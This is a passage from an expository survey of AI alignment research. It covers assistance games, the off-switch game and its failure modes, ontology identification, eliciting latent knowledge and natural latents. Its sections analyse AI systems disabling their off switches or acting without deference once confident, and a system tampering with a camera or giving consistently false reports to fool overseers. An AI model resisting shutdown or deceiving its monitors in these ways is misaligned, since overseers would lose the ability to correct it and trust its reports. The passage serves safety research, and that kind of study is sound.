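A list of preferences also gives little guidance in new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above a property to an indefinite height, which would have let landowners sue every airline that flew over their land. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in a 1946 decision that Sotala quotes. He thinks we can see why the change was reasonable only if we know what people had wanted from owning land.

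Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feelings attached to these concepts encode how good the situations are. Some evidence from rats fits this proposal. They normally dislike intensely salty tastes but come to like them when they lack salt, so the feeling depends on the animal's needs, as a measure of value should. Wanting and liking involve different brain processes, and Sotala focuses on liking because it intuitively seems closer to what people truly value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. The assistance game, introduced in the same year, keeps preferences but changes the relationship between the person and the machine.

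### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot watch a person, infer a reward function and maximize it. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own, so a robot that learns a person wants coffee in the morning would start wanting coffee itself. Giving the robot the fixed goal of maximizing the person's reward easily fixes this. The second is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is simply carrying out the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

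They therefore modeled the person and the robot as two players in a game:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and γ is the discount factor.

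The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person learns θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. They receive the same reward, but the robot can't observe it. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

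The robot is a value learner whose candidate utility functions correspond to the values of θ. The game also specifies how evidence bears on the utility function, which Dewey left open. If the robot knows how the person would act for each value of θ, it can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ after each of the person's actions.

Since θ is fixed before play begins, the robot can't make a different reward function correct by asking a leading question. This advantage depends on the assumption that people's preferences are stable. The model also avoids the hidden friend problem, because both players always see the true state of the world.

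Games in which several players have private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this one reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a plan that specifies an action for every possible θ. Since only θ is hidden, the POMDP needs just one state for each combination of world state and θ. Some optimal robot policy therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

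The reduced problem is still hard because the coordinator has so many plans for the person to choose from. With four human actions and ten values of θ, there are 4¹⁰, about a million, at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Its method also works for people who don't act perfectly rationally.

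### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

A small example shows why doing a task well differs from teaching it. A person first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who considers only the current step makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, this is worth only 1, but a robot that expects expert behavior concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the person gains 4.1 from what the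 robot does later.

Making one of each is better when 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A person who understands how the robot learns therefore has a reason to violate the robot's assumption about how people behave.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and tried to collect as much reward as it could. In an expert demonstration, the person maximized reward along the way, while in an instructive one, the person also tried to match the mix of features that the robot would expect to see under the true reward function. In an illustrated case with two areas of high reward, the instructive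 demonstration visited both, while the expert one went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its ignorance, the error in its estimated rewards and the error in the behavior it predicted (p < 0.0001 for each). The robot lost the least reward when it expected the person to be moderately competent. If it expected random behavior, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it expected perfection, many reward functions would have produced the same path. No people took part, so the experiment shows that instructive demonstrations help the robot learn, but not whether people teach this way.

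A robot that expects an expert can also be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. After two blocks, the person wants either two more at the side (shape A) or one at the side and one on top (shape B). Someone building A alone would have to place the next block at the side, while someone building B could place it in either position. If the robot initially gives A a probability b, a block at the side raises this only to

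2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is 1/3, so the robot still considers B more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side. Either way they build B, so a person who wants A can't get it when b is below 1/3.

The remedy is to have the robot expect the person to teach it. Someone who wants B can show it by placing a block on top, so the robot can take a block at the side as a signal for A. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of A, as long as it gave A some probability at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this solution is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling has no downside for the person. Many tasks don't meet these conditions, and the only test was the block-building example.

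### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has some reason to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But a machine that learns from people's actions can also learn from an attempt to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a machine would let a person do so.

In their game, a robot is considering an act whose utility U to a person it doesn't know. It can disable its off switch and act, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the act and wait, in which case the person either lets it continue, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act of utility U, the robot's incentive to defer is

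Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A person who judges perfectly allows the act exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields U when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected value of waiting is therefore never lower than that of always acting or always switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

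Suppose the act is worth +3 or −2 with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, it gets 3 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1.5. The incentive to defer is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. It comes from the information in the person's decision, much as the household robot asked about tea because the answer would be informative.

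If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, deferring is worth

0.5 × 3 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × 2 × p = 1.5 − 2.5p

This exceeds 0.5 only when p is below 0.4. If the person flips a coin, deferring is worth 0.25, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. The same is true of any switch that a random event, such as lightning, might press, because the event carries no information about U.

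People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means worse judgment. At β = 1, the person allows the good act 95% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so deferring is worth about 1.31. At β = 10, it is worth only 0.41 and the robot acts on its own. This is sometimes what people would want. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

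If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly the person's approval rises with the utility of the act, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and better human judgment strengthen the incentive, while a strong expectation that the act is good or bad weakens it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the unknown utility as a move by Nature so that standard game theory applies.

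Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it more uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When deference fades

The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot learns. Let q be the robot's probability that the act is worth +3 rather than −2. The expected value of acting is 5q − 2. When that is positive, deferring to a person who errs at rate p is better than acting only if p is below 2(1 − q)/(2 + q).

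| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 0.02 | 0.7% |

At q = 1, the robot gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and any chance of error makes disabling the switch the better choice. Yudkowsky named this the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that an uncertain agent values a shutdown order only as evidence about its goal. Once the agent has learned everything it can from people, an order to stop no longer changes its estimate of what they want, and it acts on that estimate instead of the order.

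One reply is that this does no harm if the robot has learned the right utility function, because it will do what people want anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a switch could still be useful, since a person may know a crucial fact about the world that the robot doesn't. But the reply assumes that the right function was among the candidates and that the robot interpreted the evidence correctly. If either assumption is false, the robot may become just as certain of a wrong function and resist the people who notice the error. People most need an off switch in this situation, and the robot's uncertainty about the utility function no longer protects them.

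Deference can fail earlier if the robot has another source of information. Suppose the person's diary shows whether the act is worth +3 or −2. The robot could disable the switch, read the diary and then decide, for an expected value of 1.5. Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 1.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, which assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U.

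*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually treat their goals as settled, so the argument that uncertainty about its goal gives a system reason to defer rarely applies. It also presents AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance in training might make a system stably willing to accept correction, whether or not it is uncertain about its goal.

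### An error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming mistake can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice.

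In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1. These cases contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value, while the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9. The total is therefore at most −0.6, and the person would do better not to use the robot. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

If programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command takes effect if it can, and the expected value is then negative again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Armstrong's indifference technique works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's utility, but fails if avoiding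 it raises that utility even slightly.

The theorem about the off-switch game is still correct, but it applies only to a robot with the right beliefs about the person's reward. Carey argues that people want an off switch for the cases in which the designers got something wrong. He considers it more realistic to look for guarantees that depend on one small, verified part of the program than for guarantees that depend on a flawless prior and reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had drawn the milder lesson that designers must represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Carey replies that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that this is computationally intractable.

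### When the person and the machine see different things

Even a robot with correct beliefs may sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code suits one version or the other. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

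| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a user with version 1.0 refuses because agreeing would give an average payoff of −1. A user with version 2.0 agrees because the average is +2. The expected payoff is therefore 1. The assistant can do better by running code for version 1.0 without asking and requesting permission only for version 2.0 code. The user can then infer which type of code the assistant has from whether it asks. When asked, users with version 2.0 agree and users with version 1.0 refuse, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies.

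Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user has all the relevant information that the assistant has. If the assistant has all of the user's relevant information, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can even make the assistant defer less often. Limited communication can also reduce deference, although it never lowers the expected payoff. If either side can communicate everything it observes, the other can safely make the decision alone.

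Because bypassing the user in this game is in the user's own interest, people can't treat every attempt to avoid oversight as a sign of a wrong goal, or expect a correct goal to prevent all such attempts. The model assumes a single decision, a rational user and free human feedback. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had shown earlier that the main results of the original game depend on the last of these assumptions.

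*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by giving the assistant a small set of utility functions for explicit safety goals, such as telling the truth, avoiding irreversible harm and keeping the off switch working. It proves that these are enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game. The switch counts as working if the assistant ends up off whenever it waits and the person tells it to stop. This approach no longer relies on uncertainty about the person's goals alone to make the assistant defer.

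### Assistance games at scale

Researchers had previously tested assistance games only on small problems, typically with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, based on Minecraft, a person tries to build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can move around and place or break blocks. Every correct block earns 1 point and every incorrect one loses 1, no matter who placed it.

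A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to learn how to help a person build. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan.

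The first test paired the assistant with a simulated person on houses that were not used in training. Without help, the simulated person completed 71% of the house with about 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the simulated person needed only 158 placements and removals. The assistant built about 27% of the house.

The assistant's training depends on an accurate model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared their behavior with that of several models. A model trained to build as well as possible completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while people completed 42%. It also predicted people's actions very badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning was the best compromise. These results are direct evidence against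 the assumption in early inverse reinforcement learning that people behave near-optimally.

In one study, human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones, so it had learned to treat a correction as evidence about the whole plan. The study measured helpfulness, and the assistant had no off switch to disable.

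*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly while the person's preferences change from round to round. If there are ten possible preferences and each player has five actions, there are 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and it assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect the person's later preferences.

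Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train language models in this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Since the judge would know the task, the assistant would gain little by merely convincing the user that it had succeeded.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied assistance games to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list possible interpretations of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically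 to ask clarifying questions, while asking about one-fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. A language model simulated the users, though REVOIR had to rely on its own, different model of them.

REVOIR also allows for users correcting a mistake without being asked. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1, and having to answer a question or correct a mistake reduces that value by 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9. Acting first is worth 1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, an average of 0.95, so the assistant should act. If a wrong action also did damage worth 0.5, acting first would average 0.7, and the assistant should ask. In tests on ambiguous questions where users could correct the answers, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models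 did not adapt in this way, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

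## Carrying a utility function over to a new model of the world

An assistance game defines the person's reward over a fixed set of world states that both players understand. A machine that keeps learning may adopt a new model with different states. If its utility function assigns numbers only to the states of the old model, the machine can't compare plans until the function is translated to the new model. De Blanc described this problem in May 2011. He called an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and he used the term "ontological crisis" for the moment when a new model leaves the agent's goal undefined.

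Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in that model and may not appear in it at all, so the agent no longer has anything to calculate the temperature from.

An agent's percepts (its raw observations) stay the same when its model changes, so a utility function over sequences of percepts would never need translating. AIXI avoids the problem this way. De Blanc rejected this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the effects designers care about, and an agent may try to manipulate whatever provides the signal.

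### Translating between two models

De Blanc worked out a method for finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes the agent's action as input, moves to a hidden state and outputs an observation. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ has one column for each present state, containing the probabilities of the next states. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

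The translation, φ, is another matrix. It has one column for each state of the new model, which lists the probabilities that this state corresponds to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

where the sum covers every old state r. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and the new model.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should nearly do so. He therefore added a second matrix, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones but need not be an exact inverse, and looked for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, applying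 the old transition matrix and translating the result back. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, represents these three steps and should be close to T₁ˣ.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimize

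Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums cover all actions. The first two terms test how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two test the reverse. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which gives the matrices mismatched dimensions. The version above follows his description in words.

### The corridor that turns out to be longer

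De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

He searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until no small change helps. The search found several local optima. The best of 10 runs gave this translation:

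| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal maps to the right end of the corridor, which de Blanc considered the most plausible answer. He thought a goal one step short of the end was barely defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, and found any other answer counterintuitive.

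The middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, so φ divides it almost equally between the two inner cells. This does not affect the agent's actual goal. But if the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the translated utility would be 1 in the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 in the middle one. The designers never specified a value for the middle cell, so its value would depend entirely on how φ maps the new model onto the old one.

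Some error is unavoidable, because a corridor of four cells can't reproduce every step in a corridor of five. In the new model, a step to the right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. Going through the old model gives this result a probability of only 0.36 and puts the agent at the right end with a probability of 0.50. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28 and is more likely to come back as either neighbor.

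### What structure can't determine

A method that uses only structure also fails if a symmetry of the model exchanges states that differ in value. Suppose a robot's goal is to have a lamp on behind a closed door. It can flip the lamp's switch but never sees the lamp. Its new model is an exact copy of the old one with the states renamed. One translation matches "on" with "on", and another matches it with "off". Both have a divergence of zero, because flipping the switch exchanges the two states in both models and neither state affects what the robot sees. Hill climbing from random values is equally likely to find either translation, and with the wrong one the robot will keep the lamp off.

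De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large models. The two maps for the corridor have 40 entries in total, but a model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and the maps between two such models would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. De Blanc hoped that others would do better, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

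### Diamonds without atoms

Soares gave the problem its best-known example in 2015. In it, programmers want a machine to produce diamond, and they have an atomic model of physics. They label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. They examine the machine's initial world model and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. Later the machine develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may then find no carbon atoms, in which case every outcome in the new model gets the same score.

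The machine doesn't stop acting when this happens. Let p be the tiny probability it still gives to a universe in which atoms are fundamental. The expected utility of an action a is then

p × N(a) + (1 − p) × c

where N(a) is the amount of diamond the machine expects in such a universe if it takes the action, and c is the constant score of every outcome in the nuclear model. Since c is the same for all actions, the machine chooses by N(a) alone, even if p is one in a billion. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, points out that a machine certain that atoms are fundamental would behave in exactly the same way.

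The article also describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and its resulting behavior in our universe is hard to predict.

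The example combines two difficulties. Designers may not know how a machine's model represents something they understand well, and they may not know what that thing is ultimately made of. Soares (2015), in a companion report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, shows how the first arises in Hutter's framework, where a complete description of what happened consists of a program and an interaction history. Scoring an agent by the diamond it makes requires finding the atoms inside the program. The second difficulty arises if the program describes a world governed by quantum mechanics. An accurate model would still contain something that corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

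In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed ontology identification among the open technical problems in MIRI's research program. They asked how to find the terms of a goal in a given world model, and which types of world models make this possible. Hibbard's agent, which matches a written specification to its learned model, depends on an answer to both questions.

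### Binding the labels again

Soares suggested that a machine could reinterpret its training labels whenever its model improved. It might infer what the programmers had labeled with the same methods it already needs for inferring what the world is like from sensor data. After discovering nuclei, it would return to the training data and conclude that the carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons. The training data would give it information that de Blanc's method lacks, because they connect the goal to particular things in the world as well as to the structure of a model.

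Soares also expected a solution to require world models with several levels. People rarely think of their surroundings as atoms, and the higher levels seem more relevant to describing goals. With a better understanding of such models, researchers could study how to find the right level for each label. He considered re-binding promising, but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it.

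Arbital describes a realistic machine as one that models the world in terms of wings when it designs aircraft, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. According to the article, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with models of this kind, even with unlimited computing power. The article also predicts problems well before the machine discovers any new physics, because it is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond first.

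One of its proposals is to restrict the machine to hypotheses in a language that designers can inspect. A program that AIXI considers might predict the agent's observations by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilization works them out. A search for diamond would then have to examine that civilization's thoughts. If the hypotheses were instead networks of causes and effects, designers could identify diamond as the cause of pictures of diamonds. They could also describe diamond as something whose parts each bond to four similar parts, and search for that structure after every change to the model. If the search found several candidates, the machine could ask its programmers which one they meant. But it would first have to find the programmers in its new model, which raises the same problem.

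Even a successful search can leave questions of value open. A machine that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to deciding whether to care about chimpanzees as persons, since they have some but not all of the abilities that make up a person.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such cases. If X turns out to consist of Y, one should value Y as one valued X. For example, people who valued warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The default is less helpful to someone who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and fireplaces as a single thing, because they have to decide which of two unrelated phenomena to keep valuing. It also doesn't explain how to find Y in a model.

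A commenter on the first article objected that the problem arises only because the diamond example leads people to define a goal directly in terms of a model's parts. The commenter argued that a machine that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could relearn this in the same way under a new theory of physics. This is close to Soares's own proposal, so the disagreement is mainly about how hard re-binding would be. The commenter accepted that it is difficult to make an agent care about the world at all.

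### Translating the machine's model for people

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published a decade after de Blanc's paper, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) reversed the direction of the translation. They wanted a machine to answer questions about its model in human terms, so that people could judge its plans themselves. In its announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

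In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan. The system then chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people, but the best-looking plan might involve tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering to forecast the video correctly, even though the video doesn't reveal it. The researchers therefore wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

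"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for simplicity that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space. A reporter that works as a direct translator checks all these points and converts the result into the person's variable, much as φ converts new states into old ones.

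Training could also produce a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer. It has the weakness that de Blanc saw in goals based on percepts, and will report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person. If people label only the cases they understand, both reporters give the same answers during training. Christiano and colleagues looked for properties of the reporter itself that training could penalize, and for ways each penalty could fail.

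| Penalty | Why it might favor the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs definitions of human concepts, but not a whole model of human reasoning | Its definitions may grow with the predictor's network, while the human simulator stays the same size |
| Computation time | It can reuse the predictor's conclusions | Checking trillions of variables may take longer than simulating a person |
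| Use of results that the predictor computes late | It doesn't need to wait for the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before the theft is |
| Inconsistency between answers | It describes one underlying reality | A reporter may learn to give false answers that are consistent |

They did not consider all of these objections conclusive, and thought that penalties on computation and inconsistency deserved further study.

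Christiano and colleagues used "ontology identification" for the case in which the predictor's model is probabilistic and corresponds in some way to a person's, so the main task is to find that correspondence. They were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, because a predictor might also contain learned processes with goals of their own. They thought a clash between theories of physics, as in the diamond example, was unlikely to cause trouble. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal concepts are not simply higher-level or lower-level versions of human ones and may have no short explanation.

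### When a translation must exist

The reporter's training assumes that the human concept is some function of the machine's variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when an agent can be sure of this without knowing anything about the other model's internal variables. In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may use different hidden variables, but each agent's variable must account for everything that connects the two parts.

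Alice can guarantee that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. This means that it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Bob's variable must account for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, then the value of Λ is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable must determine it too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice has a guarantee only if each of them determines Λ.

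Temperature is an approximate natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large portion of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of well-separated portions are almost independent. The goal of De Blanc's agent, which wanted to control the temperature, is therefore unusually well suited to being carried over to a new model. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about these portions and its variables account for the correlations between them, the temperature must be approximately a function of those variables.

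The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, another 1,000 flips almost always reveal that majority, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority on average.

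Many goals don't meet the conditions. The lamp behind the door leaves no trace in any observation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The total amount of diamond in the world isn't a natural latent, because it can't be determined from any single region, although designers might be able to build it up from local facts that are natural latents. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the theorem doesn't cover a new theory that corrects the old one's predictions about those parts. The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

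### Do different models learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many learning systems to converge on natural latents where these exist, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader empirical claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

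*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports the experiment closest to de Blanc's method. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations preserved enough meaning to reveal attributes of the original documents, and the method also worked on texts very different from its training data. So structure alone can be enough to match two learned representations, at least when they are as rich as those of language and have no exact symmetry like the lamp's.

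*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) obtained a similar result with embeddings learned from brain scans of different people looking at natural images. Rotating one person's embeddings was enough to translate them into another's, without any paired samples. But the researchers used maps trained on matched examples to connect artificial models' features to the brain data, and more flexible maps worked better than ones close to a rotation. The evidence for translation by structure alone is therefore stronger for two people or two machines than for a person and a machine.

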